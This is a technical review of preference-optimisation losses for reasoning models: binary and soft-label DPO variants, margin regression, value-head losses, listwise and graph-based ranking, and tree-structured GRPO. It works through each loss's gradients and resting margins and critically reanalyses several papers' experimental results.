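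The team compared the logarithmic offset with two others by training GPT-2 Large (2019) on 5,000 pairs. With the logarithmic offset, the model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the reference policy. With the raw gap as the offset, it needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. The third offset, the difference between the logarithms of the two scores, gave results in between. The logarithmic offset probably did better because it gives near-ties little weight. For a gap of 0.01, it reduces the initial derivative to about 0.01. The raw gap leaves the derivative at about one half, so pairs that are barely different still move the policy.

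### Weights and geometric averaging

A weight $w$ multiplies the whole loss of a pair, so its derivative becomes $-w\,\sigma(-m)$. This changes how fast the margin moves but not where it rests. A binary pair still has no resting margin, and a pair with a soft target keeps the same one. For a binary pair in the linearised model, doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the length of training, which late in training widens the margin by only $\ln2$, or 0.69. Weights matter more when labels conflict. If one pair marks A as better than C with a weight of 3 and another marks C as better with a weight of 1, the margin rests at $\ln3$, just as with a soft target of 0.75.

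*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts the soft label inside the logistic function. It replaces the probability of the chosen text $y_1$ with $\pi(y_1)^p\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}$, and that of the rejected text $y_2$ with the same expression after swapping the exponents. After applying this to both the policy and the reference policy and dropping the normalising constants, the loss is

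$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(2p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2p-1)m\big)$. When $p=0.5$, the pair has no effect. When $p=1$, the loss is ordinary DPO. For values in between, the derivative is initially smaller in magnitude than in ordinary DPO, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. With soft labels from the value gaps, $2p-1$ is 0.245 for A over C and 0.124 for A over B, so the initial derivatives are 0.122 and 0.062 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

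The factor $2p-1$ also acts like a smaller $\beta$ for that pair. Because the loss uses only a quarter of the margin of A over C, the pull on that pair fades more slowly as the margin grows. Beyond a margin of about 2.3, geometric averaging pulls harder than ordinary DPO. In the linearised model, its margin for A over C overtakes ordinary DPO's at about 3.6. With enough training, pairs with weak labels would end up with wider margins than pairs with strong ones. The published training curves show the earlier phase, when the margin grows more slowly than under DPO.

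The same work compared geometric averaging with soft targets in 2024, and the results give reason for caution about soft targets. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels for training PaLM 2-XS. On one task, the models wrote plans for everyday activities such as going to see a film. PaLM 2-L also judged these plans against plans by two other models.

| Training loss | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | Win rate against GPT-4 |
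|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | 83.2 | 66.2 |
| Soft targets | 76.0 | 35.7 |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5 | 72.4 |

Soft targets did worst at writing plans, although the model trained on them was, on average, the best at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The team attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text: the model learns the strength of the preferences accurately, but it writes only its most likely text, which may not be good. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, where many training examples fall in a region of low reward. The most likely action under the soft-target policy was still in that region, while the policies from the other two losses put more probability on actions with high rewards.

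The siblings show the same effect if $\beta=1$. A soft target from the value gaps gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.39 and 0.23. B is still the most likely step because the reference policy favours it and the target moves the policy only a little. At $\beta=0.1$, A has a probability of 0.90 and the problem disappears. The mismatch therefore depends at least partly on how strongly the scores move the policy, and a smaller $\beta$ might have helped the soft targets. When the team varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 for the other two losses, DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric averaging at 0.3. Geometric averaging needs a larger $\beta$ because the factor $2p-1$ scales $\beta$ down.

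### Regressing the margin on the score gap

The most direct way to use a score is to treat it as the value that the margin should have. The loss is the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\tfrac12\,(m-\eta\,g)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the score gap $g$. The derivative is $m-\eta g$, so the margin rests at $\eta g$ and training corrects errors in both directions. No step has to be the winner. A pair with equal scores also carries information, because its target is a margin of zero.

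In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) use this loss as a complete reinforcement-learning method. Their reference policy is the policy at the start of the current round, and their constant $\eta$ plays the role of $1/\beta$ here. They show that a perfect fit solves the KL-regularised problem from which DPO starts. If the margin equals the reward gap for every pair of texts, then $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r$ is the same for every text. It therefore depends only on the prompt, so the policy is the optimum from the derivation of DPO. For the siblings, with $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is the policy found earlier, with probabilities of about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01.

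The proof requires only enough pairs to connect all the texts. A over B and A over C are sufficient, because together they fix the margin of B over C. Pairing only the highest-scoring sibling with the lowest is not enough, because it fixes the odds of A against C but leaves the probability of B to side effects of training. Because Gao and colleagues start each round from the latest policy, the shifts in the odds accumulate. Two perfect rounds with the same scores would multiply the odds of A against C by 148 twice, or by about 22,000 in total.

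*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of losses that includes both regression and soft targets. Each loss measures the distance between the margin and $\eta g$. Regression uses the squared distance. The soft-target loss with $p=\sigma(\eta g)$ equals, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between the two numbers after the logistic function converts them to probabilities. Both losses are lowest when the margin equals $\eta g$. Binary DPO is the case in which this target is infinite.

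The squared loss and the soft-target loss behave differently when gaps are large. Suppose a pair has a target of 5 and a margin of 3. The derivative of the squared loss is −2, while that of the soft-target loss is $\sigma(3)-\sigma(5)=-0.04$. The squared loss therefore keeps large gaps distinct, but one badly scored pair can dominate an update. The soft-target loss limits the influence of any pair, but in practice it hardly distinguishes a target of 5 from a target of 8.

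Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also belongs to this family. It regresses the margin of every pair onto the same target, which is one half in Sun and colleagues' notation. The loss is therefore minimised at a finite margin, even with binary labels and no scores. This target happens to match the gap in node values for A over C, but it is twice the gap for A over B.

A fixed target also becomes inconsistent with three siblings. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1, but the target for that pair is also 0.5. Training on all three pairs gives the least-squares compromise, which is a margin of one third for A over B and for B over C, and two thirds for A over C. These margins are graded only because they reflect the ranking. Using score differences as targets avoids the conflict, since the gaps from A to B and from B to C always add up to the gap from A to C.

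IPO has a soft version with a target margin of $(2p-1)/2$. With soft labels from the value gaps, this is about a quarter of the gap, or 0.12 for A over C. Published formulas differ in what they multiply by $\beta$, so anyone implementing either version should check this. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* compares the difference in log-ratios with $1/(2\beta)$, which puts the margin at 0.5. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives the same target but compares it with the full margin, which already includes $\beta$. Taken literally at $\beta=0.1$, that would put the resting margin at 5.

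### A value model between the search and the policy

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, combine a binary label with a learned score. They add a small value head to the policy network, a single layer whose output $v$ lies between −1 and 1. During ordinary fine-tuning, the head learns to predict the node values from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. Preference training on sibling steps then uses a loss with three terms:

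$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)+\max\big(0,\gamma-(v_w-v_l)\big)+\big(m-[v_w-v_l]\big)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second trains the value head to rate the chosen step at least $\gamma$ above the rejected one, where $\gamma$ is a fixed constant and not a discount factor. The third regresses the margin on the value gap. The square brackets mean that this term treats the gap as a constant, so it trains the policy but not the value head.

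Writing $D$ for the value gap, the derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)+2(m-D)$, and the margin rests at

$$m^*=D+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-m^*).$$

The regression term thus keeps the margin finite, whereas the DPO term alone would push it up without limit. With both terms, the margin settles above the value gap $D$, by less than 0.25 when $D \geq 0$. On this scale, A, B and C have node values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the value head reproduces these values exactly, $D=1$ for A over C, and the margin settles at 1.12. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A against C then grow about 75,000-fold.

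Chen and colleagues analyse the third term differently. The value gap lies between −2 and 2, so the term lets the odds change by a factor between $e^{-2/\beta}$ and $e^{2/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the upper limit is about 490 million, which they treat as no limit. But the term also pulls each pair's margin towards a particular value.

The node values themselves do not appear in this loss, so the grading depends on how accurately the value head reproduces them. The second term can also erase differences between pairs. If $\gamma$ were 1, it would widen A's lead in value over B from 0.5 to 1, the same as A's lead over C. A smaller $\gamma$ would leave both leads unchanged and preserve more of what the search found.

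| Loss | Derivative with respect to the margin | Resting margin of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | $-\sigma(-m)$ | None |
| Weight on the pair | $-w\,\sigma(-m)$ | None |
| Offset | $-\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | None |
| Geometric averaging | $-(2p-1)\,\sigma(-(2p-1)m)$ | None |
| Soft target from visit counts | $\sigma(m)-0.80$ | 1.39 |
| Soft target from the value gap | $\sigma(m)-0.62$ | 0.50 |
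| Regression on the value gap | $m-0.5$ | 0.50 |
| Value-model loss, scores from −1 to 1 | $-\sigma(-m)+2(m-1)$ | 1.12 |

### The scale of the score

A binary label stays the same if someone doubles all the scores, but a graded label does not. When the margin rests at $\eta g$, the odds have grown by a factor of

$$e^{\eta g/\beta}.$$

The resting point depends on $\eta$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $\eta/\beta$, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, since it cancels in the gap. The table shows the resting point for the three siblings at different values of $\beta$, with success rates as scores and $\eta=1$. The last column is the average success rate of the resulting policy.

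| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Scoring wrong answers as −1 instead of 0 doubles every gap, which moves the policy from the row for $\beta=0.1$ to the row for $\beta=0.05$ even though the search results are the same. With marks from 1 to 5, a difference of two marks would multiply the odds by 490 million at $\beta=0.1$. Copying $\beta$ from a paper that used binary labels is therefore risky, because $\beta$ had no effect on the resting point there.

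A safer method is to decide first how far a typical pair should move the policy. Multiplying the odds by $k$ for a gap of $g$ requires $\eta=\beta\ln k/g$. A 20-fold change for the gap of 0.5 between A and C therefore requires $\eta=0.6$ at $\beta=0.1$. Changing $\beta$ can also make the visit-count target match the value-gap target. At $\beta=0.28$, the visit-count target multiplies the odds of A against C by 148, as the value gap does at $\beta=0.1$ with $\eta=1$.

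The choice of score for the target also matters. The token-level derivation of DPO accounts for the policy learning to finish better from each step, and it gives an ideal margin of A over C of 0.11, not 0.50. The odds of A over C then grow only threefold, which is the ratio of the two success rates. By that standard, a target equal to the raw gap in node values moves the policy much too far on a single step, and one based on visit counts moves it further still. A smaller $\eta$ can correct some of this, but it can't match every pair exactly because the ideal margin depends on the ratio of the success rates rather than their difference.

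### Does the implicit reward equal the utility?

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* claims a strong theoretical link between graded scores and the trained policy. A judge model gives each solution a utility $U$ between 0 and 1. According to the paper's central lemma, the implicit reward at the minimum of the DPO loss is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=U(x,y)+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the problem. If this is true, the policy learns exactly how much better one solution is than another, and it is the optimal policy for that utility.

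The proof starts from the ordinary binary loss and correctly gives its derivative as $\sigma(m)-1$, which is never zero. The next step contradicts this by assuming that the policy's preference probabilities match $\sigma(U_w-U_l)$ at the minimum.

The lemma would hold if the label for each pair were drawn at random and the better solution won with probability $\sigma(U_w-U_l)$. The average utility gap in the second phase of training was 0.24, so the worse solution would have had to win about 44 per cent of the time. Soft targets with the same probabilities would make the margins settle at the same values without the label noise. They would also need few pairs. The first phase compares the best of eight solutions with each of the other seven, and those seven pairs are enough to connect all eight.

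The published method does neither. Its formulas for building pairs always make the higher-utility solution the winner, and the printed loss contains no utility. A figure caption and a section introduction mention "utility-weighted" training, but the paper gives no formula for it. An appendix says that a comparison method, which uses the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$, has the same settings as the second phase. If "utility-weighted" means a weight on each pair, the lemma still fails, because a weight does not create a resting margin. The lemma holds only if the phrase refers to soft targets.

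As evidence for the lemma, the paper plots implicit reward against utility and reports a close linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. But binary labels can also produce a straight line. At the start of training, each of the three pairs of siblings has equal weight in the gradient. A wins twice, B wins once and loses once, and C loses twice. If nothing else affects the three probabilities, the first update changes the implicit rewards in proportion to 2, 0 and −2, apart from a shared constant. Plotted against node values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, these changes lie exactly on a straight line, although the labels don't encode the size of the gaps.

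This explanation works less well for the first phase, because the seven losing solutions each lose once and so get the same push. A close fit for these solutions would have to come from the second phase or from the network generalising between similar solutions. The slope would be a better test than the fit, because the lemma requires it to stay at exactly 1 as training continues, whereas with binary labels it would keep rising.

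Utility still affects this method through the choice of pairs. The scores allow it to compare two correct solutions, or two wrong ones, which would get the same label if solutions were only marked right or wrong. Its experiments therefore mainly test whether graded scores help build better pairs, not whether a graded loss is better than a binary one.

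## Ranking all branches at once

If a fork has ten siblings, keeping one pair uses only one of the 45 possible comparisons and discards eight of the ten scores. A loss over the whole list uses every branch the search has already generated, and it can give wide score gaps more influence than narrow ones.

### Tree Preference Optimization

Liao and colleagues designed such a loss, Tree Preference Optimization (TPO), and presented it at ICLR 2025. They trained on the same ChatGPT-scored answers they used in their test of rejected answers. Each of the 10,795 mathematics problems has ten answers: one correct and one incorrect solution from an existing dataset, and eight from Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

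The loss adds up the DPO loss over every pair of answers with different scores and gives each pair a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=-\sum_{v_i>v_j}\lambda_{ij}\log\sigma(m_{ij}),\qquad \lambda_{ij}=\left|2^{v_i}-2^{v_j}\right|\,\left|d_i-d_j\right|,\qquad d_i=\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is its margin over answer $j$. The formula takes scores between 0 and 1, so ChatGPT's marks, which run from −100 to 100, need rescaling. The discount $d_i$ depends on $\tau_i$, the answer's rank by the policy's current implicit reward, with 1 for the highest. The weighting comes from research on search engines, where mistakes near the top of the results matter most. *LiPO* (2024) had already applied it to preference training.

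With success rates as scores and natural logarithms, the weights for the three siblings depend on the policy's current ranking.

| Policy's ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| B, A, C | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

When the policy ranks the answers correctly, A over C gets two-thirds of the total weight. If the policy ranks B above A, the largest weight moves to B over C, a pair that is already in the right order. The weight on A over B, the pair that needs correcting, stays at 0.14. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the program has to rank the answers arbitrarily, because equal ranks would make every weight zero.

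The ranks also mean something different here from in a search engine, where the top result is the one a user sees first. Here the top answer has the highest implicit reward, which means its probability has grown by the largest factor, and it may not be the most likely answer. If training moved A, B and C to probabilities of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.07, A would rank first although the policy still wrote B more often. Because the scores enter only as weights, there is also no margin at which the loss stops pushing the two answers in a pair further apart.

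#### The weight on each step

TPO also changes the margin itself. It matches the steps of two answers by position and multiplies each step's contribution by one plus the cosine similarity of the two steps' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning:

$$m_{ij}=\sum_k(1+c_k)\,\beta\left[\log\rho(s_k^i)-\log\rho(s_k^j)\right].$$

Liao and colleagues introduced this weight because answers from a tree share steps, which they say reduces the margin and makes the answers harder to tell apart. But the bracket is zero for a shared step, so doubling it has no effect. Among the other steps, those with nearly the same meaning get a weight close to 2, and unrelated steps get about 1. The formula therefore gives more weight to similar steps, although their stated aim is to emphasise the steps that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

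Giving similar steps a high weight could still help in some cases, because a wrong calculation often differs from the right one by a single number. But two correct steps in different words also get a high weight, so training pushes them apart harder. Matching steps by position is also a problem, since an answer that splits one step into two misaligns every later step.

The measured benefit of the step weight is small but consistent. Removing it lowered average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.43 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 0.25 for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. Over 20 runs of each version, the difference was statistically significant on all four tests for both models. The benefit doesn't seem to come from the weight acting as a larger $\beta$, because smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results.

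#### Where the gain comes from

Removing the list loss caused a much larger drop, of 2.44 points for Qwen2-7B and 1.20 for DeepSeekMath. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 1.40, but its table supports 1.20.) A separate comparison in the appendix helps show which part of the list loss matters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|
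| None | 45.23 | 69.48 |
| DPO, one pair per problem | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| DPO, adjacent answers in the ranking | 51.63 | 72.11 |
| DPO, best answer against each of the others | 53.27 | 72.68 |
| List loss without the step weight | 54.00 | 73.11 |
| Full TPO | 54.43 | 73.36 |

For Qwen2-7B, the full method beat one-pair DPO by 3.54 points. Ordinary DPO that paired the best answer with each of the others achieved 2.38 of those points, while the ranking weights and the remaining pairs added only 0.73. For DeepSeekMath, the extra pairs accounted for about half of the gain.

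Each run made one pass over the data, so a version with nine pairs per problem trained on nine times as many pairs as a version with one. The extra pairs alone can't explain the result, because pairing adjacent answers also gives nine pairs per problem and helped much less. Adjacent answers have close scores, and ChatGPT probably put many of them in the wrong order.

Some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning. Before TPO, Qwen2-7B scored 53.92 per cent on the competition problems of MATH but only 33.90 on SVAMP, which has simple word problems. On SVAMP, it may often have given the right answer in a form that the test program did not accept. TPO raised its SVAMP score by 14.3 points and its MATH score by 1.5.

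Training on mathematics also affected programming scores. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen2-7B fell from 75.00 per cent to 68.32 with DPO and 65.85 with TPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model had seen HumanEval during its earlier training and then forgot it. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 77.44, so training against rejected answers is a more likely cause than the change of subject. TPO raised the same model's score on MBPP, another programming test, from 58.90 to 61.65, so the damage wasn't general. DeepSeekMath improved on both tests.

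### Preference graphs

A strict ranking has to put every answer above or below every other. If a checker gives only a few possible scores, the program must order equally good answers at random and then train on that order. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a preference graph, which groups answers with equal scores. Arrows run from each answer to every answer in a lower-scoring group, but not between answers in the same group.

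In one example, two of eight programs pass all of a problem's tests, three pass 60 per cent and three pass none. The graph has 21 arrows, one for each pair of programs with different scores. A strict ranking would compare all 28 pairs, including the seven with equal scores.

The loss, GraphDPO, treats each answer as the correct choice from a set that contains itself and everything below it:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\prec i}e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

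The total loss is the average of $\ell_i$ over all answers that have at least one other answer ranked below them. With two answers of different quality, it equals the DPO loss. With A, B and C, it is the average of two terms, one for choosing A from all three and one for choosing B from B and C. When all the implicit rewards are zero, the gradient pushes A up with strength 0.33, B up with 0.08 and C down with 0.42. The worst answer gets the strongest push because it ranks below all the others.

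This loss uses the order of the scores but not their size. Node values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.49 would give the same gradient as 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The tie rule suits small searches, where siblings often have equal success rates. In longer searches exact ties are rare, and the loss gives a difference of one percentage point full weight even if it is only noise. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest giving uncertain arrows a fractional weight, which would suit noisy node values, but they did not test this.

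#### The experiments

They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, with eight answers per problem sampled from the current policy. Each was a complete answer sampled independently, not a branch of a tree. The DPO baseline used the best and worst of the eight. The table shows accuracy in per cent, which for the programming set APPS is the pass rate on hidden tests.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
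|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

Adding a reference solution as the top node raised the GraphDPO scores to 92.75, 88.87 and 73.76. The large rise on MATH-500 under every method is probably due to the 2,000-token limit on answers. The base model reasons at length, so training may mostly have taught it to finish within the limit.

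GraphDPO beat DPO by about five points on all three tests, but ranking the whole list of answers explains only part of the gain. With two answers per problem, GraphDPO is DPO on the untied pairs, yet it scored 88.78 on GSM8K, higher than the DPO baseline, which chose its pair from eight answers. That difference must come from something other than the longer list, such as skipping ties or the additional KL penalty. Going from two answers to four raised the score to 92.04, and going from four to eight added only 0.38 points.

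GSM8K and MATH-500 are also weak tests of graded scores, since their answers are only right or wrong and every graph has at most two levels. APPS allows more levels, and the improvement over the untrained model there was 16.8 points on problems with two levels and 36.2 on those with four or more. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the richer graph. But the paper reports that 47 per cent of the 400 problems, or 188, had at least two levels, while putting 329 in the two-level group alone. About 212 of those 329 must be problems on which all eight programs scored the same. These include problems that the model always solved or always failed, where improvement is impossible or difficult. The larger gain could therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems.

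### Scoring each branch against its siblings

Reinforcement learning can use all the branches without forming pairs. In GRPO, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Tree-based versions use siblings as the group. The average node value of A, B and C is 0.50, so their advantages before division are 0.25, 0 and −0.25.

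This is closer to pairwise training than it looks. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of step $i$, and $\bar v$ for the average score of the $K$ siblings. Then

$$\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)\,g_i=\frac1K\sum_{i<j}(v_i-v_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

The right-hand side compares every pair and weights each comparison by the gap in score. A over C counts twice as much as A over B or B over C, as it should with graded labels.

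Dividing by the standard deviation removes part of this grading. The advantages of A, B and C become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, but siblings with values of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would get the same numbers. Differences due to luck can then move the policy as much as real ones. TreeRPO, as described in *CATPO* (2026), instead scales by the variance expected of right-or-wrong outcomes. That variance depends on the siblings' average success rate, not on the gaps between them, so small gaps stay small.

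The gradient from a DPO pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows. A policy gradient has no factor that shrinks with a margin, but the policy samples new branches throughout training. Once it rarely samples C, few batches contain C and there is little left to correct.

Tree methods differ mainly in where they branch and which branches they compare. According to *GraphPO* (2026), TreeRL branches where the policy is uncertain and scores a step by the share of answers below it that are correct. *Tree-OPO* takes partial solutions from a stronger model's Monte Carlo search and has the policy finish them. Some partial solutions are much easier to finish than others, so it adjusts the advantages for each starting point.

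#### The link with step-level DPO

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* derives the connection for a single state. It assumes that only two continuations are possible, one that succeeds with reward 1 and one that fails with reward 0. The policy writes them with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The average reward is $p$, so the advantages are $1-p$ for success and $-p$ for failure. Writing $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the expected update is

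$$p\,(1-p)\,g_w-(1-p)\,p\,g_l=p(1-p)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

The DPO update has the same bracket. If $\beta=1$ and the loss has no reference policy, the weight on the bracket is $\sigma(\log(1-p)-\log p)=1-p$. The two updates therefore point in the same direction at this state and differ only in size.

The weights can differ greatly. At a success rate of 0.75, they are 0.19 for the policy gradient and 0.25 for DPO. At a success rate of 0.01, they are 0.01 and 0.99. Under these assumptions, the policy gradient increases $p$, while DPO increases $\log p$, which puts far more emphasis on states where success is rare.

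Ordinary DPO breaks several of these assumptions. With a reference policy, the weight starts at one half whatever $p$ is. A real state also has very many continuations, and a DPO pair compares only two of them. The derivation subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, although the method does.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) removes two of these restrictions. It allows a group of any size and keeps the division. For $m$ correct and $n$ wrong answers in a group of $K$, the gradient is

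$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,(\bar g_w-\bar g_l),$$

where $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$ are the average gradients for correct and wrong answers. This is again a sum of pairwise comparisons with positive weights. The proof still requires binary rewards, and it leaves out clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far a single update can move the policy.

If training benefits mainly from the contrast between good and bad answers, small groups should be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a paper, "It Takes Two", in which GRPO with two answers per question matched GRPO with 16. The guide recommends groups of two only when the policy succeeds 30 to 70 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 81 per cent of pairs contain two failures and provide no signal.

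#### Results for search agents

Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains agents that answer questions with a search tool. For each question, the policy writes a few complete attempts, then starts new branches from randomly chosen steps in them. Since a branch starts about halfway along on average, it takes about half as much computation as a new attempt. Two attempts with two branches each therefore give six answers for about the same computation as four separate attempts.

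The advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with answers in the same tree and one with all answers to the question. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average scores on four tests that require several searches, when it uses the equivalent of about four attempts per question.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO on independent attempts | 31.8 |
| Tree, comparison within the tree only | Training collapsed |
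| Tree, comparison across trees only | 33.8 |
| Tree, both comparisons | 36.8 |

The more efficient sampling accounts for 2.0 of the 5.0 points gained, and comparing answers within trees accounts for the other 3.0. Used alone, this comparison is unreliable when a tree has only three answers, but with seven it no longer collapsed and scored 34.6.

Trees had the largest advantage over independent attempts when sampling was limited. With sampling equivalent to two attempts per question, the scores were 31.6 with trees and 14.9 without. With the equivalent of 16 attempts, they were 37.3 for the best tree shape and 33.9 without trees. Branching in the middle of an agent's step lowered the score to 22.2, below ordinary GRPO. The experiments do not include DPO, so they don't test whether the similar gradients lead to similar results.

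#### Results for questions about images

*Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lyu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares siblings throughout the tree. The policy branches every 100 tokens, or earlier if it writes a marker showing that it is looking at the image again. A finished answer's value is its reward, and every other node's value is the average of its children's values. Each branch's advantage is its value minus the siblings' average, divided by their standard deviation.

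The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on geometry problems with diagrams. On the Geometry3K test, the smaller model's score rose from 27.83 per cent to 42.64 with GRPO, 45.09 with DAPO (the better of two newer GRPO variants) and 49.91 with the tree method. The larger model scored 51.31 with GRPO, 53.26 with DAPO and 56.07 with the tree method. When the larger model was trained on a second dataset, the tree method beat DAPO by only 0.03 points on that dataset's own test.

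The tree method led GRPO by 2.0 to 8.7 points at 11 checkpoints with equal computation, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. However, the method also stores recent branches and trains on them again. Lyu and colleagues did not test it without this replay, so some of the gain may come from reusing data.

The choice of branching points mattered less here than in the agent experiments, perhaps because cutting a paragraph of reasoning in half does less harm than cutting an agent's search request. Branching only at fixed lengths scored 48.35, 1.56 points below the combined rule. Branching only at the marker scored 45.17 because the model seldom wrote the marker.

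### The place of DPO in 2026

By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer during training, had become the usual way to train reasoning models. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) calls it the standard and names GRPO as a representative method. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used. Both papers build on this approach rather than survey what laboratories do, so they are weak evidence of how completely it has displaced DPO. Lyu and colleagues compare their method with several kinds of reinforcement learning but not with DPO, which also suggests that reinforcement learning had become the usual choice.

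In the *Beyond Pairs* experiments, DPO and GRPO both used answers from the current policy and finished within 1.5 points of each other on all three tests, so the move to reinforcement learning does not mean that DPO performs much worse on the same samples. Reinforcement learning has mainly replaced the practice of building a fixed set of pairs before training. Monte Carlo search fits that older practice well, but its rounds depend on one another, so it runs slowly on hardware designed to generate many texts in parallel. Tree-GRPO avoids this by generating all its first attempts together and then all its branches together.

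Fixed pairs still have a practical advantage when each label takes a lot of time or money to obtain, as with human judgements or long tests, because the same labels can be reused in many training runs. A policy gradient needs new answers and new scores as the policy changes.

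## Evidence on graded against binary labels

The cleanest test of graded labels would be to train a model twice on the same pairs, once with a loss that uses the score gaps and once with a loss that ignores them. Most published comparisons also change the pairs, the search or the amount of data, any of which can raise accuracy on its own. In the Tree Preference Optimization experiments, for example, most of Qwen2-7B's gain over one-pair DPO came from using more pairs.

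### Eight strategies and a judge

The boldest claims for graded labels appear in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, which doesn't use a search tree. For each of 450 mathematics problems, the team prompted a model for one solution in each of eight styles, such as calculating directly, working backwards from the goal or checking every step. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored the 3,600 solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence. It also chose how to weight the three scores when combining them into a utility between 0 and 1. The model then tried to repair the 1,247 solutions with a utility below 0.4, without seeing the correct answer or the utility. The judge gave 88 per cent of the repairs a utility of at least 0.6.

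The first phase of training used 3,150 strategy pairs, which compared the best of the eight solutions with each of the other seven. The second phase used 2,680 execution pairs, which were meant to compare two solutions in the same style so that the model would learn to carry out a strategy better. But according to the published counts, 1,989 of the execution pairs contain two original solutions. The team sampled only one original per style, so these pairs must compare different styles.

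The table shows accuracy in per cent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on held-out problems.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Binary DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Strategy pairs only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
| Both phases | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |

The full method beat binary DPO by 4.5 to 5.6 points in every comparison across seven models and three test sets. The team also varied the share of second-phase data and measured win rates on held-out preference comparisons. With a quarter of the data, the full method scored 45.6 per cent, 1.2 points below binary DPO. It led by 1.9 points with half the data and by 2.5 points with all of it (58.9 against 56.4 per cent). Two other models showed the same crossover.

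The team attributes the difference to binary labels giving stronger gradients when data are scarce. But the printed loss leaves out the utilities, so a given pair produces the same gradient under either method. The difference must come from which pairs each method uses and in what order.

Besides allowing pairs of two correct or two wrong solutions, the full method puts the best of the eight in every strategy pair, adds repaired solutions and trains in two phases. The number of pairs may also differ. No experiment tests these changes separately, so the 4.5-point lead on DeepMath is evidence for the whole procedure rather than for graded labels.

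Learning to choose a strategy doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. After the first phase, DeepSeek-R1 picked the judge's favourite strategy for 76 per cent of problems, up from 44 per cent, but its average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, and accuracy fell in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and test set. Most of the improvement came in the second phase, when repaired solutions were added to the data. These solutions appear in 691 of the execution pairs, so part of the gain may have come from the model's own corrections.

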